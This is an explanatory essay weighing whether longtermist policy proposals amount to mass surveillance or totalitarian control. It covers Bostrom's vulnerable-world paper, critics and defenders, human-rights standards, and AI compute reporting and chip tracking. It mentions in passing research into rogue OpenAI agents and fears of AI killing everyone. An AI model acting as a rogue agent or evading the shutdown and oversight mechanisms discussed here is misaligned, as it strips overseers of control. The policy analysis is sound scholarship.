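# What longtermist organizations have asked governments to do, and whether it amounts to totalitarian control

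## The charge that longtermism leads to totalitarian control

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the 2000s and 2010s. They argue that trillions of people have yet to live if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One of them, Toby Ord, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of such a catastrophe within a century is about one in six.

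Many longtermists came to the view through effective altruism, a wider movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money and time can do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and take no special interest in the far future, but their political critics rarely distinguish them from longtermists.

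The totalitarian charge is the claim that longtermist reasoning about existential risk justifies, or leads to, mass surveillance, suspended liberties or unaccountable rule. It has two main forms. Philosophers and writers on the left base the charge on longtermist theory, mainly on one 2019 paper. Libertarians and American nationalists base it on bills, lobbying and donors, and senior US officials adopted a version of their argument in autumn 2026.

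### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" and who at the time directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most draws so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physics had turned out differently in the 1930s, so that anyone with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could set off a nuclear explosion. Some people would do it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and cities would be destroyed.

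Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot watch and intercept their citizens well enough to stop every serious crime, and no authority above the states can reliably make them cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop of more than 50 percent in world GDP lasting more than a decade.

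Black balls can cause disaster in several ways. Some let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as in the glass-and-battery story. Bostrom calls these type-1 vulnerabilities. Others give a few powerful states strong reasons to strike first, or give millions of people small reasons to do something that adds up to disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. A last kind causes disaster through bad luck. Surveillance of citizens matters mainly for type 1. When the danger comes from rivalry between states, Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might well increase it.

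He then considers four ways to stabilize such a world. He thinks stopping technology altogether is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, although holding back particular dangerous lines of research can make sense. He argues that changing people's motives does little against type 1, because nobody knows how many would-be destroyers a given black ball would require. It might take hundreds, or perhaps a single one anywhere on Earth. If the uncertainty spreads evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the number of such people removes only about 5 to 10 percent of the risk, since a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten. Bostrom gives the same range. The other two ways are preventive policing and global governance, and he holds that a general ability to stabilize the world would need both.

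Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" for preventive policing. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the scheme could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He thinks it would plausibly pay for itself at that price through savings on police, courts and prisons.

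Other passages give critics stronger evidence than the vignette, which uses satirical names and on its own might be read as a dystopian thought experiment. Bostrom argues that a threat might become visible only days or hours ahead, too late to start building such a system, and that a state might therefore develop the capability early and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. If a single misuse of some biotechnology could kill billions, he writes, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued privacy too highly would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He adds that, as far as this one argument goes, a dominant superpower could in theory satisfactorily impose the remedy on everyone else.

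Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether more surveillance or world government would be good on balance. He also warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could intrude on every part of life, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His practical suggestions are far milder than the tag. They include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and tighter know-your-customer rules (a duty on a seller to establish who a buyer is) for biotechnology suppliers. He also suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not just anybody can buy a machine.

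Readers disagree about what Bostrom's paper recommends. A journalist at The Next Web (2019) summarized its remedies as a ubiquitous surveillance state and a one-world government, while noting that Bostrom did not endorse the hypothesis as correct. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defended him, saying that critics often misread him and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom's claim is conditional but describes it too narrowly. Bostrom also writes, in his summary for policymakers, that any *general* capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. He concludes that his argument gives a pro tanto reason for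 stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

### From one paper to a whole philosophy

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, used the paper in a case against longtermism itself. In 2021 Torres published a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and several essays. One of them, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, traces longtermism to Bostrom and points to the large sums his institute received from the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

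Critics reason that if trillions of people may yet live, even a minute cut in the probability of extinction is worth more, in expectation, than thousands of lives today. Almost any harm to people now alive, including the loss of their liberty, looks small by comparison. Bostrom has described a measure that would cut the risk, so on this argument a consistent longtermist should be willing to build it. In a later interview with Farsight, a futures magazine, Torres pointed to a more recent case. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *Time* that states should be ready to attack data centers in countries that break a ban on advanced AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres takes his reasoning to be that a nuclear war might leave three billion people to carry on, whereas a hostile AI would leave nobody.

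The charge is weak where it extends Bostrom's remedy to everyone who shares his concern for the future. His argument for surveillance does not depend on future people. He set the threshold at 15 percent of the present population because he thought a disaster of that size was bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The reason to want the tags comes from believing his hypothesis, which a person can do without caring about the distant future and which a longtermist can reject. Longtermism does support part of the charge, because the more a person thinks is at stake, the greater the present sacrifice that person should accept for the same reduction in risk, whatever the facts about biotechnology.

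Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, written while he was a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, addresses the weak step in the argument. He grants that many of the criticisms apply to Bostrom but denies that they apply to later longtermists such as Ord, who do not rely on adding up well-being across all possible people. On surveillance, he argues that Bostrom misidentifies the threat. The existential risks so far, from nuclear and biological weapons and climate change, have come mostly from state militaries and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of new biotechnology and AI. Watching every citizen would therefore require enormous sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, and a longtermist who weighs the two should reject it.

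The reply succeeds against the claim that longtermists *must* want mass surveillance, but it would no longer hold if some technology did let individuals cause mass destruction. Belfield himself considers a nuclear weapon that anyone with a microwave could build. He does not say that liberty would prevail in that case, and offers only the general consequentialist defenses, which are to dispute the scenario or to point out that rival moral theories also permit terrible acts to avert something worse.

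A second exchange concerned a quotation from Bostrom. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, complained that Torres had quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk priority "one, two, three and four" but had cut the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres reprinted her whole text in *A Harmful Idea*, with objections between the paragraphs, and noted that she was defending her employer. The missing words matter because, with them, the sentence describes what one moral theory implies and does not commit anyone who rejects that theory.

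A milder worry came from inside the field and does not depend on what longtermists must logically accept. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, a blend of longtermist ethics, utilitarianism and high hopes for technology that a small, unrepresentative group had made dominant. They argued that its assumptions lend themselves to misuse, since a government that accepts an existential threat can treat it as a security emergency and handle it outside ordinary politics. They proposed separating the study of extinction from longtermist ethics, bringing in people with other values and making policy recommendations through more democratic means. Belfield's reply does not address the worry about misuse, because officials who read about existential threats may not share his view of where the threats come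 from.

Critics also reject the defense that Bostrom was only conducting a thought experiment. They point out that he made turnkey totalitarianism central to public appearances, including a TED talk and an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, and that the essay was published as a book in German. This point has some force, since someone who presents an idea to a mass audience presumably wants people to consider it. But a talk is not a request to a government, and in this reply the critics name no organization that made such a request.

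By 2026, critics on the left had shifted their emphasis from the power of the state toward the power of the rich. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) contends in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in *The New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The feared outcome here is unaccountable rule by the owners of technology companies, which would not require surveillance through freedom tags.

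### The libertarian and nationalist form

The second form of the charge starts from the observation that a network of donors is funding a campaign to restrict AI, and has little to do with Bostrom. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires. The argument is easier to check when critics quote legislation. In 2024, for example, the technology lawyer Neil Chilson quoted a model bill that provided for permits and emergency powers.

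In September 2026 the Trump administration came close to making the complaint official policy. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that its technology could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Nolan and Forlini attribute the hostility to the administration's wish to avoid regulating AI, which it feared would lose ground to China and unsettle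 a stock market that AI shares had driven up.

A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the network's builders. Amodei denies any link to the movement, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The phrase about hypothetical people is a fair if hostile description of a longtermist premise. Much of the rest of the memo, including what it says about veganism and abortion, concerns what kind of people effective altruists are and has no bearing on surveillance or emergency powers.

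Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, made the accusation of authoritarianism outright. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for *The Free Press*, Sankar (2026) compares effective altruists who warn of doom to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into humanity's future and with it a right to make others comply. He calls them "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, summarizes his thesis as a claim that they are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The comparison depends on coercion. Lenin's party was not prepared to give up power if it lost a vote, whereas a group that lobbies Congress can fail, and often does. To support the analogy, a critic would have to show that the laws these groups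 want would take decisions away from legislatures, courts or voters.

Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on September 22, 2026, gives a more specific account of how such control would arise. He argues that would-be regulators, some of whom run AI companies, want to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He thinks a ban on uncontrolled research, "enforced through tyrannical means", would leave the public ignorant of the state of AI and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He takes the movement's vision of the future from *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known figures in AI safety. In the happier scenario, the US government merges the AI labs under presidential control, pushes China into international control of advanced computers, and ends up with a world government run by a benevolent AI. Petti has a point that this is an alarming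 idea of a good ending, but *AI 2027* is a forecast told as a story, and nobody has put it before a legislature.

Petti also borrows a label from the left, Torres's TESCREAL. It is an acronym for seven overlapping outlooks, starting with transhumanism, the belief in using technology to enhance human beings, and ending with effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* spells out the parts. Torres applies the label to both AI's builders and its doomsayers, and Petti agrees that the two groups share basic assumptions. He objects to the concentration of power, no matter who holds it.

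Nationalist critics support small government less consistently. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wants federal contracts to require AI companies to disclose the values they train into their models, accept government audits and certify that the systems will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". He writes in *Misanthropic Altruism* that machines the government buys must serve the American people and not "some present or future humanity". He objects more to the people who would steer AI, and to their loyalties, than to state power over AI.

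The movement's defenders have mostly responded with arguments that don't help anyone judge a bill. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, points to $1.4 billion in donations to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives are promoting the attacks, but concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings. Both may be right, but people who give to malaria charities can still have bad ideas about licensing, and self-interested critics can still interpret a statute correctly.

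### What each form predicts

The charge can be tested because each form of it implies something about what longtermists will ask governments to do. The relevant organizations are longtermist-funded bodies, which get much of their money from funders who cite the long-run future or existential risk, whether or not their staff are longtermists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a prominent funder of such work on AI. The main evidence is a policy ask, a measure that a body urges a government to adopt. Ideas that a body explores and employees' personal views are weaker evidence, and this includes the freedom tag and the *AI 2027* scenarios.

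If Torres is right, longtermist organizations can be expected to ask for powers over whole populations, because the feared culprit could be anyone. They would want these powers set up before an emergency, and would favor an international authority that can overrule countries which refuse on grounds of privacy. If Belfield's account of the threat is right, they would instead propose duties for governments, laboratories and large companies, but not for ordinary citizens. Cremer and Kemp's worry would be supported by proposals for exceptional powers that are justified by experts, give the public little say and have no clear end. Gyauch-Lewis's would be supported by rules that strengthen the richest AI companies.

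The libertarian form of the charge predicts that longtermist organizations will ask governments to ban private research or require permits for it, approve only a few firms, give an agency emergency powers, and limit models that anyone can download. None of this requires the state to watch the general public. A bill that made a dozen AI developers apply for permits would therefore count against Torres's prediction and in favor of Petti's. Nationalists expect requests for policies that place American companies under foreign or international control or slow them relative to Chinese ones.

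## How to judge whether a proposal amounts to mass surveillance or suspended liberties

To compare these predictions with real proposals, a reader must find out who is asking for a measure, and then how much power it would give and over whom. People often skip both steps in public arguments. Critics quote an alarming sentence by someone a longtermist foundation once paid, defenders quote a harmless one, and neither side shows what any organization has asked a government to do.

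### Who is asking

A few donors supply much of the money for work on existential risk. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, so many of the documents that critics quote carry the old name. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it has helped them give over $4 billion. Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025.

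A grant from Coefficient Giving does not make an organization longtermist, so a reader needs to know what the grant was for. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety work since 2015, but it has also funded late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns for more housing and for farm animals. In November 2026 it promised another $3.5 billion to programs recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates health charities, bringing the commitment to $4.5 billion over three years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

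The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn also gave to Bostrom's institute and co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, among others. The Future of Life Institute owes much of its wealth to cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. It makes grants and lobbies governments in its own name, so it can appear in the evidence as a funder or as the organization making the request.

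These donors may also have a financial interest in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI, and names the OpenAI Foundation and AI lab employees among the other funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated rogue OpenAI agents, was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen's piece appeared. Donors who own AI shares could gain from rules that shut out small competitors, as in Gyauch-Lewis's version of the charge, but they could also lose from rules that slow the whole industry. Only the text of a proposal can show which it would do.

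A proposal is harder to attribute to longtermism when a coalition endorses it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, and its co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Its endorsement of a bill is good evidence of what the Future of Life Institute will support, but weak evidence that longtermism inspired the bill, because many members may have joined for other reasons.

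An organization's funding doesn't establish its motive. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has received money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone now alive. A reader who cares nothing for distant generations could accept that argument, so the trillions of future people in Torres's case against longtermism aren't needed to explain why MIRI wants an international halt. MIRI's proposals are still relevant evidence, because the charge is also about where reasoning from existential risk leads, but they can't show that concern for future people is to blame.

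### How much weight a document deserves

Draft law is the best evidence of what an organization wants, followed by official recommendations, research papers and employees' blog posts. An organization that writes or endorses a bill has settled on exact words for the powers it wants, and those words would bind people if the bill passed. An official recommendation, such as testimony to a legislature or a reply to a government consultation, commits the organization but usually leaves the details open. A research paper is weaker evidence because researchers may work out how a policy would function without wanting it.

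A paper can both analyze a policy and favor it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers a regime under which the US government would track and license both the hardware for advanced AI and the creation of the models. The paper is legal research, but it also calls such a regime "one promising strategy" and describes regulating these models as a national security imperative. It would be wrong to cite it as a demand for licenses or to treat it as a neutral survey.

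A blog post from April 2023 shows why the ranking matters. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed measures that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from AI powerful enough to transform society. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy and sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Four of his ideas are plainly coercive:

- The government would require security features on cutting-edge chips. These could check that owners obey export controls, monitor what the chips are doing without leaking trade secrets, limit how they can be used, or allow somebody to shut them down remotely in an emergency.
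- It would track such chips, and anyone who wanted to bring together a large mass of them would need a license.
- It would also track the development of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and developers would need a license to make one.
- Large computing clusters and training runs would have a means of rapid shutdown, for example a power switch with no network connection.

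Muehlhauser would also control the export of frontier models "to anyone". He suggested one possible threshold, the amount of computing that $1 billion could buy at the time. His other ideas include security and testing requirements, confidential reports of accidents, money for safety research, clearer liability for harm, and a narrow antitrust exemption so developers could cooperate on safety.

He introduced the list by writing, "These are my own tentative opinions, not Open Philanthropy's," so a critic who cites it as Open Philanthropy's program ignores an explicit disclaimer. He added that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out in enough detail to put into effect. He also thought that the United States generally regulates too much.

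But defenders can't dismiss the post as private musing either, because Open Philanthropy published it on its own website, and Muehlhauser invited readers with skills, networks or funding to fill in a form if they wanted to develop the ideas or advocate for them. Other employees could see the replies. The list is good evidence of what an influential grantmaker favored in 2023, and a useful guide to what the organizations he funded might later request. If one of those organizations put chip tracking into a bill, it would make sense to judge the bill itself, because its wording and safeguards may differ from his.

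### Five questions about the measure itself

Once a proposal has an owner, the same five questions apply to it whatever the owner's philosophy:

1. Whom would the authorities watch: everyone, the customers of some industry, or a handful of companies?
2. What would they collect?
3. What triggers the measure? It might be an individual suspicion, a fixed threshold, a declared emergency, or nothing at all.
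4. What could officials forbid or seize?
5. Who reviews their decisions, and when does the power end?

The first three questions decide whether a proposal amounts to mass surveillance, which means that the authorities would routinely collect information about the conduct or communications of a whole population without suspecting anybody in particular. Whether it suspends liberties depends mainly on the fourth question, since that means setting aside ordinary rights such as speech, movement, property or judicial review. Whether it creates unaccountable rule depends on the fifth. A troubling answer to one question does not imply troubling answers to the rest. For example, an agency that could close any AI company without appeal would be alarming even if it collected no information about private citizens.

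Using standards that scholars and judges developed for other purposes helps guard against bias, since it would be easy to choose questions that every proposal would fail or every proposal would pass.

Political scientists define "totalitarian" narrowly. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, apply it to a regime that has eliminated almost all independent political, economic and social life, follows a guiding utopian ideology, mobilizes people on a vast scale, and has leaders who rule without defined limits. Very few governments qualify. Of 125 countries that were not stable democracies between 1978 and 1987, they found only nine with the worst possible ratings for political rights and civil liberties in every year. A regime that tolerates some pluralism and lacks an elaborate ideology may be merely authoritarian. Linz, in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian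 Regimes*, emphasizes "completely organizing political life and society" rather than mass terror, which is not part of the definition.

By this standard no single statute about computer chips is totalitarian, and neither is Bostrom's scheme if parties, churches and businesses remain independent. The definition is too blunt for judging proposals because it describes a whole regime, and almost no measure short of one would meet it. Critics could prefer Hannah Arendt's account, in which totalitarianism seeks "permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life", as Brooker reports it in *Non-Democratic Regimes*. A camera around every neck comes closer to that, though watching people is not the same as dominating them. The question about review should adopt Linz's concern with limits and with whether any independent institutions survive that could refuse an order.

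### Emergencies that have not happened yet

International law has more precise standards for emergencies. Most countries, including the United States, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 4 allows a state to suspend, or "derogate from," some of its duties under the treaty during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 1984 a group of experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to spell out what the article demands, and the United Nations published the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The principles are a detailed but non-binding interpretation of the treaty.

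Under the principles, the danger must be actual or imminent and affect the whole population. The government has to proclaim the emergency, tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it is suspending and why, and end the suspension in the shortest time possible. The legislature must review the measures promptly and periodically, and people who think the measures go too far must have a remedy. Some rights can't be suspended in any emergency, including freedom from torture and freedom of thought. The government's opinion that a measure is necessary isn't enough to justify it. *General Comments and Recommendations* records that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, also requires any departure from normal trial procedures to be strictly necessary.

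Under one passage, a state may not suspend rights merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". Most arguments about existential risk from engineered pandemics or superhuman AI concern that kind of danger, one that experts expect or fear but that has not arrived. Someone who shares Bostrom's worries could reply that a threat might appear only hours before it kills millions, so waiting for imminent danger would make prevention impossible.

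The reply is weaker than it seems, because a state can do a lot without suspending any rights. The Siracusa experts wanted legislatures to set emergency procedures in advance. They also distinguished suspensions from the ordinary limits that the treaty permits on certain rights. A state can impose those limits without an emergency if a law provides for them, they serve a legitimate aim, they are no more restrictive than necessary, and people can challenge their abuse. These conditions could allow a state to require permits for handling a deadly virus, but not to close the courts because of a forecast.

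The principles are less helpful about equipment that a state builds and leaves idle. Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism" is an example, since nobody need lose a right until an official switches the system on. Muehlhauser thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during a dangerous period in the future than to slow it now, and an emergency switch in a data center is likewise a power held in reserve. Bostrom's system would act on people and the data center switch on machines, but for both, the fifth question has to cover the use of the power as well as the passage of the law, including who may use it, on what evidence, and how quickly a court or legislature can reverse the decision.

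The Covenant contains no general right to property, so seizing a company's chips would not by itself require a government to derogate from the treaty. But critics reasonably count such a seizure as a lost liberty, so the fourth question includes it.

### What a court required of mass surveillance

Judges have already examined one real system of bulk surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of British and American eavesdropping in 2013, journalists and civil liberties groups challenged the British program. *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021) defines bulk interception as collecting, keeping and examining the private communications of vast numbers of people, perhaps millions. British agencies chose the cables most likely to carry foreign messages of interest, intercepted everything on them, and used search terms to select what analysts could read.

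In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may need bulk interception against serious external threats, but allowed it only with "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the start. Its necessity and proportionality must be assessed at every stage, and an independent authority must supervise it and review it afterward.

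The British system failed on three points, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). A government minister approved the warrants, applications for warrants did not include the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for an identified person, for instance by email address, without prior internal authorization. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the ruling concerned a law from 2000 that Britain had already replaced. Sweden lost a companion case the same day, although the judges approved of the main features of its system. The Swedish system's weaknesses included poor safeguards for passing intelligence to foreign partners and no effective review afterward.

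The court looks for eight things in a country's law, including the grounds for interception, the circumstances in which a person's messages may be intercepted, the rules for selecting and using material, time limits, and independent supervision. These eight correspond closely to four of the five questions. None corresponds to the remaining question, about what officials can forbid or seize, because interception by itself does not forbid anything. The Siracusa Principles address that question by requiring that a measure be no more severe than necessary.

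A program can be lawful and still be mass surveillance, as the Human Rights Law Centre concludes from this ruling in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally…*. Good oversight would have made the British program more acceptable without reducing the number of people whose messages it collected. A longtermist organization that proposed a system for reading everyone's email would therefore confirm part of the charge, even if judges supervised the system well.

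### Two points of comparison

Bostrom's monitoring scheme is at the severe end of the scale. Ordinary bank reporting, which most people in democracies live with and seldom think about, is near the mild end. Under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks identify their customers, report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and report smaller transactions they find suspicious.

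| Question | Bostrom's monitoring scheme | US bank reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Everybody | Bank customers, with reports on a minority of them |
| What is collected | Continuous video and sound | Identity and details of certain transactions |
| What triggers it | Nothing for collection; suspicious behavior for a closer look | A large cash transaction, or the bank's suspicion |
| What officials can forbid or seize | They can question a wearer or send police before any crime | The report forbids nothing, but it can start an investigation |
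| Who reviews it, and when it ends | People and machines check the officers; no end date | Courts can rule on the law, but customers don't learn of suspicion reports; no end date |

Bostrom's scheme is mass surveillance on any reasonable definition. Bank reporting falls short of mass surveillance because most transactions never reach the government. Still, banks and other businesses file millions of cash reports a year without suspecting the customer of anything, and a person who splits up deposits to avoid a report commits a crime even if the money came from a legal source. A proposal that imposes less on people than bank reporting does would hardly support Torres's prediction. It might still be a bad law, and civil libertarians who object to bank reporting could consistently object to it too.

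Proposals have to be compared one question at a time, without a total score. A permit system for ten AI companies could watch far fewer people than bank reporting does but forbid far more. Muehlhauser's list doesn't have enough detail to answer every question. He identifies the people affected, mainly owners of advanced chips and developers of frontier models, and suggests thresholds. He doesn't say whether a developer could appeal if refused a license, who could order a shutdown, or when any of the powers would lapse. These omissions mean little in a post of tentative ideas, but in a bill they would support the complaint about unaccountable power.

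### Misreadings to avoid

Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis is a thought experiment, though critics sometimes treat it as a demand. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes what a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes a passage in which he says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. A reader who thinks the hypothesis improbable should therefore find the case weak, and its costs may easily outweigh it. Defenders would still be wrong to dismiss the paper as irrelevant, because it is evidence of where a leading thinker's argument led and a reason to check whether any organization followed it.

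Selective quotation is harder to spot, because each quotation may be accurate. From Muehlhauser's list alone, a defender could quote accident reporting, which Muehlhauser compares to aviation rules, and a critic could quote remote shutdown. A reader can avoid this by taking the highest-ranking document each major organization has produced on a subject and reading the strongest power it proposes together with the limits on that power. An extreme bill counts against the group that wrote it even if ten other groups wrote mild ones, but it doesn't show what the other groups want.

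The word "surveillance" can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean watching individuals. Epidemiologists use it for tracking disease, and a laboratory that tests sewage for a virus may learn nothing about any one person. In AI policy, officials might track chips from manufacturer to data center. When Muehlhauser's list appeared and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted it, one early critic took the security features on chips for a plan for total surveillance, at least of computers. That qualification matters because a government that knows where every advanced chip is may still know nothing about what its citizens read or whom they meet.

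Records about objects can still become records about people. The European judges refused to assume that data about a message, such as its time, place and recipient, reveals less than the message itself, because in bulk such data can show a person's movements and social circle. For chips, germs or DNA, the test is whether officials could connect a record to an identifiable person, and how many people that would affect. That number can grow without any change in the law. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports stayed in place for more than fifty years while prices rose about eightfold, so banks came to report much smaller sums in real terms. Some hobbyists similarly fear that a computing threshold that covers only data centers at first might later cover a powerful machine in somebody's home, because old server hardware gets cheaper every year.

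## Reporting large training runs and tracking AI chips

The amount of computing a rule covers determines whether it could apply to a home computer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months in data centers. Developers measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP used, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a legal duty applies.

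In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues explain why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Officials can count chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

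Belfield had argued against Torres that existential risks come mostly from states and large companies, and a policy aimed at data centers fits that view. The paper also warns that badly designed rules on computing could harm privacy and concentrate power, and it recommends not regulating small-scale computing.

### Reporting a training run

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. It set the reporting threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its legal authority was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defense.

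In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also enforces export controls, proposed a permanent procedure in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a developer would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one within six months. The owner of a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second would do the same.
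2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training plans, its defenses against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer follow-up questions.
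4. A company that dropped below the thresholds would confirm this for seven more quarters and could then stop writing.

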